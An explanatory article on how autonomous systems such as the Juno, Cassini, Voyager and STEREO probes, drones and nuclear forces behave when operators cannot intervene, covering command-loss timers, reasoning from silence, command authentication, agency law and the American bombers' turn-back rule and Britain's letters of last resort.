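# Autonomous systems beyond their operators' reach: when to finish the mission, when to stop, and what safeguards apply

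## When operators cannot intervene: causes and basic terms

An autonomous system is a machine or program that carries out a task without a person directing each step. Most such systems have an operator, the person or organisation entitled to command, correct or stop them, and designers usually rely on the operator to handle situations the design did not foresee. The operator may be unable to do this because the system is too far away, an enemy is jamming its radio link, or the staff on duty have too many other machines to watch or are dead. Loss of contact means any condition in which operators cannot intervene in time. During loss of contact, the system has only the instructions that people wrote earlier.

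A space probe arriving at Jupiter is a simple case of the problem. After coasting for years, it must fire its main engine for 35 minutes to slow down enough for the planet's gravity to capture it. A radio signal takes nearly 48 minutes to reach Earth. Both figures come from a real mission, described in the Jet Propulsion Laboratory's announcement *NASA's Juno Spacecraft to Kick into Planned Autopilot for July 4 Jupiter* (2016). In this hypothetical case, one of the sensors that keep the engine pointing the right way has failed minutes before the burn. When controllers learn that the engine has started, the burn has already been over for about 13 minutes, and a correction sent then would reach the craft an hour after the engine shut down.

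If the on-board software stops the burn to protect the craft, the probe flies past Jupiter and probably never returns. If the burn continues with a bad sensor, the engine may push in the wrong direction, which would also lose the mission. A slow approach can leave some margin. BepiColombo, a European and Japanese probe, completed only about 77% of its planned burn at Mercury in November 2026 and still entered orbit, according to CBS News' *Spacecraft overcomes glitch to reach Mercury's orbit after 8-year journey*. When should a system in this position continue its mission, especially if it is damaged and the next step is irreversible? Which safeguards make continuing or stopping acceptable?

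### Causes of lost contact

Distance is the cause that engineers can calculate best. Mission controllers learn of an event after the one-way light time, and must allow at least the two-way light time for a message and its reply, as ESA's *Spacecraft event time vs. Earth receive time* explains. A signal takes a little over a second to reach the Moon, according to NASA (2011). For Mars, *IP in Deep Space* (2026), a working draft from the internet standards body IETF, gives 4 to 24 minutes one way, depending on the planets' orbital positions. *Communication Delays, Disruptions, and Blackouts for Crewed Mars Missions*, by McBrayer, Chai and Judd, calculates a maximum delay of about 22 minutes across four possible crewed trajectories. The delay at Saturn was 1 hour and 24 minutes when the Cassini probe arrived, according to JPL's *Cassini Spacecraft At Saturn's Doorstep* (2004).

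Whether a given delay matters depends on how fast things go wrong. Badger (2018), in *Spacecraft Dormancy Autonomy Analysis for a Crewed Martian Mission*, studied a ship that waits empty in Mars orbit while its crew works on the surface, and used a measure that applies well beyond spaceflight. *Time to criticality* is the time between the first sign of a problem and the moment when the problem critically affects operations, if no human intervenes. The definition implies a test. Operators can intervene in time only if

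2*s* + *h* < *c*

where *s* is the one-way signal time, *h* the time that people need to notice the problem, decide and send a command, and *c* the time to criticality. Take a leak that turns critical after 30 minutes and a ground team that needs 10 minutes to respond. On the Moon the team has time to spare. On Mars, with a signal time of 20 minutes, the command arrives after 50 minutes, and for that leak the operators might as well not exist. The radio link is in perfect order throughout.

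The other causes act on the same three quantities. A broken or jammed link makes *s* infinite until contact is restored. Radios fail, and terrain, tunnels and seawater block signals. The Sun also interrupts contact with Mars. About every 26 months it comes between Earth and Mars, an alignment called conjunction, and charged particles near the Sun distort any signal that passes close to it. The length of the interruption depends on the radio band. McBrayer and colleagues assumed that contact fails when Mars appears within 2 degrees of the Sun, which happens for about 12 days on average at each conjunction. A limit of 1 degree gives about 3 days, and a limit of 10 degrees gives about 67. A relay station well ahead of Earth or behind it on its orbit could carry signals around the Sun, but would add roughly five minutes of delay each way.

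Unlike these natural obstacles, jamming is deliberate, and whoever does it may know how the system responds to losing its link. If a drone flies home whenever it loses its signal, a jammer is enough to protect the target.

In other cases the link works but *c* is too small. A missile closing on a ship, or a car whose tyre bursts, leaves no time for a person to decide. The National Research Council's *Autonomous Vehicles in Support of Naval Operations* (2005) reproduced a scale of autonomy from the American X-45 programme, which developed an experimental uncrewed combat aircraft. At the upper two levels, the third and fourth, the aircraft acts by itself when response times are too short for the operator. The third level still lets the operator override or cancel within a set time, but the fourth does not include this power. The Council also observed that no single level describes a whole vehicle,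 since each activity within a mission can have its own. Loss of contact can likewise differ between activities. For example, an operator may be able to change a drone's destination but not to stop it hitting a wire.

A shortage of staff makes *h* large. If one remote operator looks after ten driverless vehicles, each call for help takes three minutes, and a flooded road stops all ten at once, the last vehicle waits 27 minutes before the operator looks at it. Operators can also be short of data. An operator who can send commands but doesn't know what is happening on board is in contact only formally. Badger found that the second strongest reason for autonomy on the Mars ship, after time to criticality, was that people on the ground would know less about the ship because of the delay and the link's limited capacity. On the International Space Station, by contrast, ground staff do nearly all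 the analysis of sensor data.

Finally, the operators may be dead, unconscious or absent. NASA's *HR-39*, a rule for crewed spacecraft, requires that the system be able to run by itself any function whose loss would be catastrophic. The rationale covers both a lost link with Earth and a crew that is unavailable or incapacitated. In either case, the system must be able to "safe itself", meaning put itself into a condition that keeps the crew alive.

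### Planned or unplanned, temporary or permanent

What a system should do depends on why it lost contact, whether anyone expected the loss, and whether contact will come back.

Conjunction is temporary, and engineers know the dates years ahead, so they put robots on Mars into a protective mode and suspend their activities until the Sun has moved out of the way. McBrayer and colleagues point out that a crewed mission cannot do this, because the crew's work has to continue. Shorter gaps of this kind occur daily. In their reference mission, a ship orbiting Mars has a line of sight to a northern landing site for just under 8 hours at a time, then loses it for almost 17.

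Planned and permanent loss of the ability to intervene is less familiar outside the military. The National Research Council described smart bombs and guided weapons as "point, fire, and forget" systems, with no human interaction after release. The operator accepts this beforehand and has to exercise all judgement when deciding whether to release the weapon.

Unplanned losses of contact are harder to handle because a temporary loss and a permanent one look the same from on board at first. A passing storm, a jammer and the destruction of the control centre can all produce silence. Holding position and waiting suits a ten-minute interruption but may be ruinous if contact never returns. Following a rule written for the death of the operators when the cause is a loose cable can be far more dangerous.

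### Failure, safe states and the point of no return

Engineers classify systems by what they do after a failure. A *fail-safe* system enters a safe state. A train's air brakes, for example, engage if the pressure in the brake pipe drops. A *fail-operational* system keeps performing its function, like an automatic landing system with enough spare channels to complete the landing if one fails. In a *fail-deadly* system, the failure triggers the action, as in a nuclear force set up to retaliate if communication from its commanders stops. Fail-safe and fail-deadly systems can use the same mechanism, in which the loss of a signal triggers an action, and differ only in what that action is.

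A *safe state* is a condition that the system can hold for a known time without causing new harm. A train standing on open track with its brakes on is in a safe state. So is a hovering drone, but only until its battery runs down. The *point of no return* is the moment after which nobody can undo an action or safely abandon it. For example, before every take-off, airline pilots calculate the speed above which the aircraft can no longer stop on the remaining runway.

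To *abort* is to give up the mission and start a procedure meant to save the system or protect others. A *fallback* is any behaviour a system switches to when it can no longer operate as planned, and it may well preserve part of the mission.

### The possible defaults

A default is the behaviour that designers choose in advance for when no operator can respond. Each of the five main defaults works in some situations and does damage in others.

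| Default | Where it works | Where it does damage |
|---|---|---|
| Stop and wait | A train on open track; a rover on Mars | An aeroplane in flight; a car on a level crossing |
| Return | A drone with a full battery and a clear route home | The same drone with too little charge to get there |
| Finish the current step, then stop | A crane lowering a load; a probe braking into orbit | A step that relies on the part that has just failed |
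| Finish the whole mission | A survey submarine whose only way out from under the ice lies ahead | An attack that the operators have been trying to call off |
| Disable oneself | A drifting sea mine | A ventilator with a patient attached |

Stopping protects people only when it leaves the machine in a safe state. It is widely regarded as the safest option, and for machines on the ground it often is. A stopped train usually stays where it is and harms nobody, although if it is on fire in a tunnel, it may be better to drive out first. An aeroplane that stops moving through the air loses its lift and falls. The probe at Jupiter can hardly be said to stop at all, because shutting down the engine ends the burn but the craft continues past the planet at many kilometres per second.

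The right default can also change within a single journey. An airliner that loses an engine during takeoff should stop if it is below its decision speed and continue the takeoff if it is above it, though the two moments may be a second apart. One machine can also need different defaults for different functions at the same moment. Cassini's engineers programmed it to complete its braking burn through any emergency, while JPL was ready to let the scientific observations stop. So there is often no single answer to what a system should do when it loses contact. Designers have to answer that question for each phase and each function, and check each time whether a safe state is within reach.

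### Authority, fitness and harm

Disputes about these systems tend to run together three matters that need separate answers.

One question is whether the operator authorised the action. *Delegated authority* is permission that an operator gives in advance for the system to take certain actions without asking again. It may have an *expiry*, a limit on time, place or number of actions after which the authority ends unless the operator renews it. The probe's controllers wrote and transmitted the burn sequence and want it to run, so the burn remains authorised even while they are silent.

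Whether the system is still fit to act depends on its present condition. Operators normally give permission to a machine they believe is working properly. The probe with the failed sensor still has full authority to act, but its fitness is now in doubt. A patrol drone may have the opposite problem if it is in perfect working order an hour after its permission ran out. More redundancy would not help the drone, nor would a clearer mandate help the probe.

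Whether a risky action is justified also depends on who bears the harm if it goes wrong. If a burn fails at Jupiter, the owners lose a spacecraft and the scientists lose years of work, but these are largely the people who chose the risk. If stopping means certain loss of the mission, even a one-in-three chance of reaching orbit is worth taking, provided that a failed burn endangers nothing else and the craft would be of little use after flying past. The same odds would not justify a gamble with a damaged delivery drone above a crowded street, because the people below had no part in the decision and gain nothing from the delivery, and the drone's owner has no right to accept the risk for them.

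## How a system decides that contact is lost

The system cannot begin any of these defaults until it has classed a silence as a loss of contact. It receives no message when contact is lost, so nearly all designs rely on a timer that measures how long the silence has lasted.

### Heartbeats and command-loss timers

A *heartbeat* is a short message that the control station sends at regular intervals, often about once a second, even when the operator has no new instructions. Without it, the machine could not tell a broken link from an operator who is letting it continue. Each heartbeat restarts a timer on board. If the timer reaches its limit, the *timeout*, before the next heartbeat arrives, the software treats contact as lost and starts the fallback.

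A heartbeat sent automatically by a computer at the control station will continue even if the operator is asleep or dead. To check that a train driver is alert, railways make the driver press a pedal or button every so often, and the train brakes if the driver fails to do so. Designers therefore have to decide whether the timer should check the link or the operator.

A distant spacecraft can't receive messages constantly because the large antennas on Earth serve many missions. To detect lost contact, it uses a *command-loss timer*, which runs for days and restarts whenever a valid command arrives. Controllers sometimes send a command only to reset this timer. SpaceRef's *Voyager Mission Operations Status Report 21-27 April 2001* (2001) lists a timer reset as the only command that NASA's Voyager 1 probe received that week.

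Morgan (2011), in *Resolving the Difficulties Encountered by JPL Interplanetary Robotic Spacecraft in Flight*, describes how the timer worked on Cassini, the Saturn probe:

1. The timer counts down second by second from a default of several days. Any command from Earth sets it back to the default.
2. At zero, the software turns off non-essential equipment, points the main antenna at the Sun (near which Earth always appears from Saturn) and puts the radio into a configuration that the ground team knows. It then waits 15 hours for a command.
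3. If none arrives, the software begins to replace radio parts with their spares, one group at a time, and waits five to seven hours after each change.
4. After about 5 days and 20 hours it switches to the backup main computer, which runs the whole series again.
5. A single valid command ends the process, and Cassini stays in the configuration that received it.

Each pause lasts at least two round trips of a radio signal, so the ground team has time to try the new configuration. The series has no last step. *Fault Protection Techniques in JPL Spacecraft*, an earlier paper by Morgan, explains that JPL's engineers normally make an automatic response disable itself after its final action, so that a false alarm cannot repeat it for ever. They exempt the command-loss response because, if it stopped while a broken receiver was switched on, nobody could send the command to restart it.

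The Voyager probes' software eventually stops trying to restore contact. According to Ludwig and Taylor, in *Voyager Telecommunications*, it tries its series of swaps four times and then disables the series. Two weeks after the first attempt, a stored programme takes over, which collects scientific data and transmits them to Earth until the craft stops working. The designers' choice to finish the mission without an operator was easy, because a probe leaving the solar system endangers nobody by sending measurements home.

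Timeouts range from seconds for a drone to days for a space probe. A timeout must be longer than the normal gap between messages. Voyager's controllers send a reset about once a week, so a three-day timer would run out every week. The timeout must also be shorter than the time to criticality minus the time the fallback needs. If a drone will hit a hillside in 40 seconds and needs 10 seconds to climb over it, the timeout must be under 30 seconds. As Badger points out, designers can lengthen the time to criticality, for example by giving the machine automatic functions that keep a fault under control while it waits.

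### How long to wait

Between these limits, a short timeout causes false alarms and a long one lets the machine continue for longer without control. In an invented example, a drone flies at 20 metres per second and its link drops out 20 times per flight for harmless reasons. Dropout lengths follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 10 seconds, so the fraction lasting longer than *T* seconds is e^(−*T*/10). With a timeout of *T* seconds, the expected number of false alarms per flight is therefore 20 × e^(−*T*/10).

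| Timeout | False alarms per flight | Distance flown before the drone reacts |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 12.1 | 100 metres |
| 15 seconds | 4.5 | 300 metres |
| 30 seconds | 1.0 | 600 metres |
| 45 seconds | 0.2 | 900 metres |
| 60 seconds | 0.05 | 1,200 metres |

If every false alarm sends the drone home, a 5-second timeout makes the drone useless for deliveries. A 45-second timeout cuts short only about one flight in five, but after a real loss of contact the drone flies 900 metres before it responds.

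The best compromise depends on what each error costs. Let *N* be the number of harmless dropouts per flight, *m* their mean length, *a* the cost of a false alarm, *p* the chance of a genuine loss on any flight, and *k* the cost of each second that the drone then flies on. The expected cost per flight is

*aN* e^(−*T*/*m*) + *pkT*

which is lowest when

*T* = *m* ln(*aN* / *mpk*)

If contact is genuinely lost on one flight in 100, and each second of flying on is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the best timeout is 30 seconds. Over a crowded street, each second might be a hundred times as bad, and the best timeout would fall to 7 seconds. The timeout depends on the logarithm of that ratio, so even a tenfold error in estimating it changes the answer by only 23 seconds.

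The exponential assumption makes long timeouts look better than they are. It implies that only one dropout in 400 lasts more than a minute, but a hill between the drone and its control station can block the signal for several minutes. Designers need records of dropouts along the actual route, especially the longest ones.

They can also use more than one time limit, with a mild response that starts early because it is easy to reverse. If the drone hovers after 5 seconds without contact and turns for home only after 45, the 12 short alarms add about two minutes of hovering per flight, and the drone never flies more than about 100 metres without control. Delivery drones use timed steps like these.

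### What silence does not reveal

When the timer runs out, it shows how long the system has gone without a signal, but not why. Different causes need different responses, and only some of them leave evidence on board.

| Cause of the silence | Possible evidence on board | Response that may help |
|---|---|---|
| The receiver has failed | It fails a self-test | Switch to the spare |
| The antenna points the wrong way | Sensors show an unexpected orientation | Turn towards the operators |
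| An enemy is jamming the link | Strong noise on the operators' frequency | Change frequency or leave the area |
| The operators are busy or have made a mistake | A radio signal that contains no commands | Wait |
| The operators are gone | None beyond the silence itself | Follow instructions written for that case |

When Cassini lost contact, its software assumed that something on the craft had failed, without trying to diagnose the cause. Morgan lists several other possible causes, such as a broken antenna on Earth or radio interference, but the craft can repair only a fault on board. The assumption is therefore reasonable even when it is probably wrong, as long as trying the spare parts does no harm.

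People on the ground face the same ambiguity. In October 2024 the signal from Voyager 1 appeared to stop entirely. Live Science's *Voyager 1 loses contact with NASA, turns on retro transmitter* reports that the probe's protective software had probably switched from the main transmitter to a much fainter one, last used in 1981. Engineers sent a command on 22 October to test this idea and re-established contact two days later.

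Bayes' rule shows how weakly silence can support the conclusion that the operators are dead. For a silence *S* and the hypothesis *G* that the operators are gone, the rule is

P(*G* | *S*) = P(*S* | *G*) P(*G*) / [P(*S* | *G*) P(*G*) + P(*S* | not *G*) P(not *G*)]

Take three invented probabilities for a remote machine in a given month. The chance that its operators are gone for good is 1 in 100,000, and silence is then certain. The chance that an ordinary cause produces a silence of at least three days is 1 in 100. This second figure includes a chance of 1 in 1,000 that the machine's own receiver fails permanently. After three days of silence, the probability that the operators are gone is about

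0.00001 / (0.00001 + 0.01) ≈ 0.001

The silence has made this explanation a hundred times more probable, but the odds against it are still about 1,000 to 1.

Waiting longer helps only up to a point. Even if the silence lasts long enough to rule out every temporary cause, a dead receiver could still explain it. The calculation then becomes 0.00001 / (0.00001 + 0.001), or about 1%, and further waiting will not raise it. The machine needs other evidence, such as a receiver self-test, a broadcast from an unrelated station or a second link by a different route. Passing a self-test that detects 99 out of 100 receiver failures would raise the probability to about one half. That is still far too uncertain to justify an irreversible action, which is a serious problem for nuclear systems that treat silence as a sign of attack.

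The same silence would be strong evidence that contact is lost if ordinary long outages were much rarer. But the strength of that evidence depends directly on how often three-week outages occur, and designers rarely know that frequency to within a factor of ten.

### Voyager 2 and STEREO-B

On 6 April 1978, protective software on Voyager 2 switched the probe from its main receiver to the spare. Controllers then discovered that a capacitor in the spare had already failed. They switched the probe back to the main receiver, which failed soon afterwards. For seven days nobody could command the probe. Then the software switched to the damaged spare again, and Voyager 2 has depended on it ever since.

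The software that made the switch was almost certainly the command-loss response, though Ludwig and Taylor, who give this account, do not name it. Of the five protective programmes they list, it is the one that swaps receiving equipment, and the seven-day delay also fits a command-loss timer. They do not explain the first switch either, but they note that the timer can run out because of a mistake or a station fault on Earth, with nothing wrong on the craft.

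The first switch moved a working probe onto a defective spare receiver, because the software was written on the assumption that the spare worked. Nothing in this account shows that the switching broke the main receiver. A week later the same mechanism saved the mission, because once the main receiver had failed, no command from Earth could have selected the spare.

The damaged receiver has made every later command harder to send. A healthy Voyager receiver can follow a signal across about 100 kilohertz, but this one needs a signal within about 100 hertz of its best frequency. A temperature change of a quarter of a degree shifts that frequency by about 100 hertz. Controllers have had to measure the frequency about twice a week, and after some changes to the craft's equipment they send no commands for up to three days while the temperature settles.

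NASA launched two probes, STEREO-A and STEREO-B, in 2006 to observe the Sun from different positions. According to NASA project slides (2015), each had a hardware command-loss timer that restarted the probe after 72.3 hours without a command. This suited a mission with daily contacts, but in 2015 both probes were due to pass behind the Sun and lose contact for months. Controllers could not change the timer, so the probes would keep restarting every three days. Based on the dates in the slides, STEREO-B would restart about 20 times and STEREO-A about 35 times.

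The team tested the procedure first. STEREO-A passed in July 2014, and the test of STEREO-B began on 27 September. On 1 October the timer ran out on schedule and the probe restarted. Its last data before the restart showed no problem. Afterwards, ground stations received a very weak signal, which soon faded.

*Loss of Contact with STEREO Behind* (Cowing, 2014) gives NASA's explanation. After a restart, the probe's star tracker, a camera that works out the craft's orientation from the stars, had to find its guide stars again. This had taken 12 minutes after a restart three days earlier, and sometimes it had taken days. Gyroscopes were supposed to take over in the meantime, but one had failed and was sending false readings. The software may then have fired the thrusters to stop a rotation that didn't exist. That would have set the probe spinning and could have turned its solar panels away from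 the Sun until the batteries were empty. NASA had only three packets of data from after the restart, so it could not confirm this last part.

The timer worked as intended, but the restart did the damage by interrupting a working star tracker on a craft with no reliable substitute. A restart would have been almost harmless on a new craft, but according to NASA, each probe was by then down to one working gyroscope unit. Cancro and Trela (2009), in *STEREO Fault Protection Challenges and Lessons Learned*, report that the budget did not allow a full set of spares and that STEREO-A lost its first gyroscope unit only six months after launch.

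In a status report, NASA (2014) announced a review board, partly to protect STEREO-A against a similar failure. Controllers next detected a signal from STEREO-B on 21 August 2016 (SpaceNews), but never returned the probe to service.

An adjustable timer like Voyager's would have avoided the repeated restarts, because controllers could have lengthened it before an expected silence. A fixed hardware timer, however, still works when the software has crashed, and no mistaken command can turn it off. A design could combine the two with a hardware timer that accepts a longer setting for one expected silence and then returns to its normal value.

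### Forged and replayed commands

An attacker can also fake a signal. A fake heartbeat can keep the timer from running out, so the machine continues its mission as if its operators were still supervising it. Fake commands can give the attacker control of the machine.

The usual defence, which heartbeats need as much as commands do, is a secret key that the operator and the machine share. The control station uses the key and the text of each message to calculate a short code, which it attaches to the message. The machine repeats the calculation and discards the message if the codes differ.

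An attacker can get past the code by *replay*, which means recording a genuine message and transmitting it again later. To prevent this, each message also contains a number that increases every time, and the machine rejects any number that is not higher than the last one it accepted. However, an attacker can jam the machine's receiver while recording a command, then transmit the recording hours later. If the machine has accepted no newer message by then, it will accept the recording, because the code is correct and the number is high enough. If the command includes an expiry time, the machine can reject it, but only if its own clock has stayed accurate during the silence.

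These checks can also lock out the rightful operators. If a fault corrupts the key or the clock, the machine discards every genuine command, and its command-loss timer runs down as if nobody were transmitting. A restart that erases the stored message number may make old recordings of commands usable again. Storing a second key that the operators use only for recovery is safer than letting the machine accept unprotected commands after a long silence, which an attacker could cause by jamming the link.

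Even a perfect authentication code proves only that the sender has the key, so anyone who captures a control station with the key inside will pass every check.

### When contact returns

On Cassini, a single valid command ended the command-loss response. That rule works badly on an unreliable link, where a drone could switch between its fallback and normal control every few seconds. The machine can instead wait before accepting that contact has returned, as it does before deciding that contact is lost. For example, it could require 30 seconds of steady heartbeats before resuming its mission. It should obey an order to stop without this delay, unless stopping would itself be dangerous, as it would be halfway through a landing.

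The operator's information is out of date by then. The machine may have moved, used fuel or switched to spare parts, so it should report its condition and recent actions before the operator gives new orders. This can be slow. According to Morgan, Cassini transmitted at 5 bits per second after entering safe mode, so a one-kilobyte report would take about 27 minutes. In 2003 engineers added a second automatic step, which switched to the main antenna an hour later and raised the rate to 1,896 bits per second, at which the same report would take about four seconds.

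It may also be unclear who is in command. If a backup control centre took over while contact was lost, two teams may hold valid keys and send conflicting orders. A workable rule is that the machine obeys one controller at a time and reports which one. Control passes to another controller only when the current one hands it over, or when a higher authority named in advance orders the change.

Old orders are another hazard. Messages held at a relay station can arrive late or in the wrong order, and an instruction to land at a certain site may come through after the site has filled with people. If messages are numbered in sequence, the machine can discard any order older than one it has already received. Numbering does not help if the old order arrives first, so each order also needs an expiry time and, where possible, a condition the machine can check, such as whether the landing site is clear.

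Morgan describes how JPL spacecraft handle work interrupted by a loss of contact. The response depends on how important the stored sequence of commands is. If a fault response cancels an ordinary sequence, such as an observation, the craft does not restart it, because the work can usually wait for the ground team to decide what to do next. A critical sequence, such as a braking burn, cannot wait for new instructions, so it pauses only until the fault response has finished and then continues.

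## Authority granted in advance, and when it ends

A probe that resumes its braking burn after a fault is carrying out a decision its operators made weeks or months earlier. Most people would call the burn the operators' act, even if the operators were all asleep at the time. But if the same probe used its fuel to visit a moon that nobody had mentioned, most people would call the detour a malfunction. The operators are equally out of reach in both cases, so the difference must be what they authorised beforehand.

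What an autonomous system does after losing contact counts as its operator's act if the operator had the right to order it and the instructions cover it and are still in force. Suppose a hospital sends blood to a rural clinic by drone, and the link fails on the way. Landing at the clinic is the hospital's act, but landing on a neighbour's roof is not, because the hospital has no right to use the roof and so cannot give the drone that right. If a storm grounds the drone on a hillside and it takes off again two days later, it is following an order that nobody meant to last that long.

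Liability for damage is separate from authorisation, so the hospital may owe the neighbour for a broken roof even though it never authorised the landing.

### Four forms of delegation

Operators can delegate authority in four main forms, which differ in how much the operator settles beforehand.

| Form | Example | What the operator settles | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed plan | A timed engine burn | Every action and its time | The situation changes and the plan stays the same |
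| Bounded choice | A drone that may land at any of five listed sites | The list of permitted actions | Nothing on the list suits the situation |
| Goal with discretion | A rover sent to a crater by any safe route | The result and some limits | The machine reaches the goal in a way the operator would have forbidden |
| Standby authority | Voyager's stored programme for a probe that can no longer hear Earth | The condition that starts it, and what follows | A false alarm starts it |

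An operator can read a fixed plan from beginning to end before approving it. Bounded choice, in which the machine picks from a set of permitted actions, is harder to review because the possible sequences multiply. A machine that chooses among three actions ten times in a row can produce 59,049 sequences, and the operator has probably examined very few of them. When the operator gives the machine a goal and discretion over how to reach it, the operator approves no particular action and has to rely on limits and on tests of the machine's past behaviour.

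Standby authority begins only when contact is lost, and it may consist of a fixed plan, a list of choices or wide discretion. It makes false alarms more serious. A delivery drone that wrongly registers a loss of contact flies home and wastes a trip, but a machine with standby authority gains a new power while its operators are alive, well and unaware of the change. Anyone who wants the machine to act can also try to trigger that authority by cutting off contact.

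### The law on human agents

Courts have dealt for centuries with people who act on behalf of others they cannot reach. In agency law, a *principal* gives authority to an *agent*. That authority normally ends when the principal dies. Under the older common-law rule, it ended immediately, even if the agent had not heard of the death, but modern American law generally lets it last until the agent learns of the death.

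Traditionally, an agent's authority ended when the principal lost mental capacity, so a power of attorney became useless just when an ageing principal needed it. Legislatures responded with the *durable power of attorney*, which survives the principal's incapacity but not the principal's death. Some durable powers, called springing powers, are a form of standby authority that takes effect only when the principal becomes incapable. A well-known weakness is that somebody must first establish the incapacity, and a bank may refuse to deal with the agent until a doctor certifies it.

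A machine that followed the ordinary rule would stop when its operator died. But most operators are organisations, and a company keeps its authority even if everyone in its control room dies. The practical problem is deciding in advance who takes over.

An agent who cannot reach the principal may sometimes go beyond the instructions. *Agency of necessity*, the doctrine that permits this, works without the principal's knowledge or will and makes otherwise unauthorised acts valid, as *Global Technology and Modern Commercial Agency of Necessity* explains. A casebook from the legal publisher Thomson Reuters gives four conditions:

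- The principal has entrusted property to the agent.
- There is a commercial need for the action or expense.
- Contacting the owner is impossible or extraordinarily difficult.
- The agent acts in good faith.

The UK Supreme Court's *Petroleo Brasileiro S.A. v E.N.E. Kos 1 Limited* (2012) states the requirements more strictly for someone who holds another's goods. That person must have acted in an emergency, for the sole benefit of the cargo, when it was impossible to communicate with its owners. One of the older cases the judgment reviews closely resembles the situation of a machine out of contact. In the 1870s, towards the end of the Franco-Prussian War, the ship *Argos* carried petroleum from London to Le Havre. The port was full of munitions, and the authorities had forbidden anyone to land flammable cargo. Nobody came to collect the petroleum from the outer harbour. The captain waited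 as long as the port allowed and then took it back to London. The Privy Council, a British court of appeal, made the shippers pay for the return voyage. It reasoned that the captain's authority came from necessity, and that he would not have had it if he could have obtained instructions.

*The Winson*, a House of Lords decision reported in 1982, is the leading modern case. A ship carrying wheat to Bombay ran onto a reef in the South China Sea. Salvors stored the wheat in Manila and asked the owners' solicitors to collect it, but got no answer. The owners refused to pay part of the storage bill, arguing that the salvors could have reached them at any time. Lord Diplock replied that impossibility of communication matters only when an agent commits the owner to a contract with a third party. People who only look after goods already in their possession can recover the cost if the owner has given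 no instructions.

The Supreme Court therefore classes *The Winson* as a decision about *bailment*, the law on holding other people's goods, not agency of necessity. It treats *Great Northern Railway v Swaffield* (1874) the same way, although lawyers often cite that case for the doctrine. A railway company had paid to stable a horse for four months because its owner would not collect it. The 1874 judges drew on earlier cases about agency of necessity, but in the Supreme Court's view the facts involved "no emergency and no agency". The company had to look after the horse because the alternative was to leave it on the road, where it would have endangered itself and other people.

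The two rules apply under different conditions, and the difference matters for machines. An agent may exceed instructions at the principal's expense only in an emergency and when contact is really lost. The duty to take care of property the agent holds continues after the contract ends, whether or not the owner answers. Neither rule lets the agent pursue a new aim on the principal's behalf. The captain of the *Argos* could save the petroleum, but could not have traded it for wine, even at a good price.

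### Where the comparison with machines fails

The captain had no written rule to follow and used his own judgement. When a machine goes beyond its normal instructions, it is either following an emergency rule that its designers wrote or trained into it, or malfunctioning. Only the emergency rule gives it authority, and that authority was granted in advance. Agency of necessity therefore adds nothing to what a machine may do, though designers can borrow its conditions. For example, a rule might let a cargo drone leave its approved route only if the link is down, the cargo or people nearby are in danger, and no listed action would remove the danger.

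Human agents also owe duties to the principal and may have to pay damages if they break them. A machine has no assets to pay damages with, and the threat of a lawsuit does not deter it. The law relies on courts to review an agent's actions afterward. This works well enough in disputes over goods such as wheat and petroleum, because a court can order one side to compensate the other, but it comes too late when the act has killed someone.

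The number of agents also matters, because a thousand drones running the same software may all make the same mistake at about the same time, whereas a captain who misjudges an emergency harms one cargo.

The comparison also leaves open whether an agent can have actual authority to act against the principal's interests. Lawyers have long debated this question, which Leow takes up from a 2017 article by Sarah Worthington. The wording of an instruction may still cover an act after circumstances have made that act harmful to the person who gave the instruction, and a machine with a fixed plan will follow the wording.

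### American bombers that turned back

Nuclear forces have had to answer these questions with the highest stakes, and three countries chose very different designs.

In the 1950s American commanders feared that a Soviet attack would destroy their bombers on the ground while leaders were still deciding how to respond. The Air Force chief of staff described a solution in a 1958 memorandum, which the U.S. State Department published as *Memorandum From Chief of Staff, USAF, to the JCS*. The bombers would take off on warning and head for their targets, but every crew had orders to turn back at a given point on the route unless it received a "go" word. Under this rule, called *positive control*, a crew that hears nothing never uses its weapons. He wrote that he had instructed the bomber command to launch its alert force automatically under this rule in a defence emergency, starting on 1 March 1958.

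In tests, 95% of the aircraft received the "go" word. At that rate, if the president had ordered an attack by 100 bombers, about five crews would have gone home because they never got the message. If crews had instead been told to attack unless recalled, the same failure rate would have sent about five bombers on to their targets after a false alarm. Jamming could also have sent the bombers home, so positive control made retaliation somewhat less certain in order to make an accidental war less likely.

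The chief of staff did not want to launch missiles on the same uncertain warnings, because nobody could turn a missile back. He claimed that launching bombers on a false alarm would not carry "the slightest risk". That was too optimistic. Bombers carrying nuclear weapons on airborne patrol later crashed in Spain in 1966 and in Greenland in 1968, and both accidents scattered plutonium.

*Time*'s *The Safety Catch On the Deterrent*, a report from the period, adds that the turning point varied with every mission and that crews ordered to proceed still had to check the order with their base. Some public doubt remained. The novel *Fail-Safe* (1962) imagined a nuclear war started by accident, and the film *Dr. Strangelove* imagined one started by a mad general. Possibly in response, the Air Force made a film to show that the president controlled the weapons, but according to the National Security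 Archive, it never used the film publicly.

Positive control did not cover every American nuclear weapon either. Documents declassified decades later show that in the late 1950s President Eisenhower authorized some senior commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons in specified emergencies if they could not get his decision in time.

### Britain's letters of last resort

A British prime minister gives instructions in advance to the captains of the four submarines that carry the country's Trident nuclear missiles. Portal Obronny's *Nowy premier Zjednoczonego Królestwa i listy ostateczne* describes the procedure that awaited Andy Burnham when he took office in July 2026. The chief of the defence staff explains what a single missile can do. The prime minister then writes four identical letters alone and by hand, and each submarine keeps one in a safe. The letters apply if a nuclear attack has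 destroyed the government and killed or incapacitated both the prime minister and a second person the prime minister has named to decide.

Before opening the letter, the captain must conclude that the state no longer exists and that no link to the government or military command remains. One reported check is whether the submarine can still receive BBC Radio 4, a national radio station. TWZ's *Letters Of Last Resort Are Post-Apocalyptic Orders for UK Vanguard Sub Crews* describes a series of such checks. They provide evidence independent of the command link, since a broken naval transmitter would not stop BBC broadcasts.

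Only part of this account rests on official documents. In *Command options for PMs' apocalypse letters to nuke sub captains not held*, Pashby describes what the Ministry of Defence has confirmed in response to freedom-of-information requests. In 2015 the ministry acknowledged the letters and said they are kept only until a later version replaces them. In July 2026 it searched for documents on what the letters may contain and found none. It suggested asking the Cabinet Office, which administers the letters.

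The contents of the letters of last resort are known only from less formal sources. The usual list has four options: retaliate, do not retaliate, use your own judgement, or place the submarine under an ally's command. The UK Defence Journal traces this list to a 2008 BBC documentary. A list printed by the Guardian in 2016 and quoted by Pashby has no explicit order to hold fire and includes "Go to Australia" as a separate option. Forces News qualifies its version with "as far as we know".

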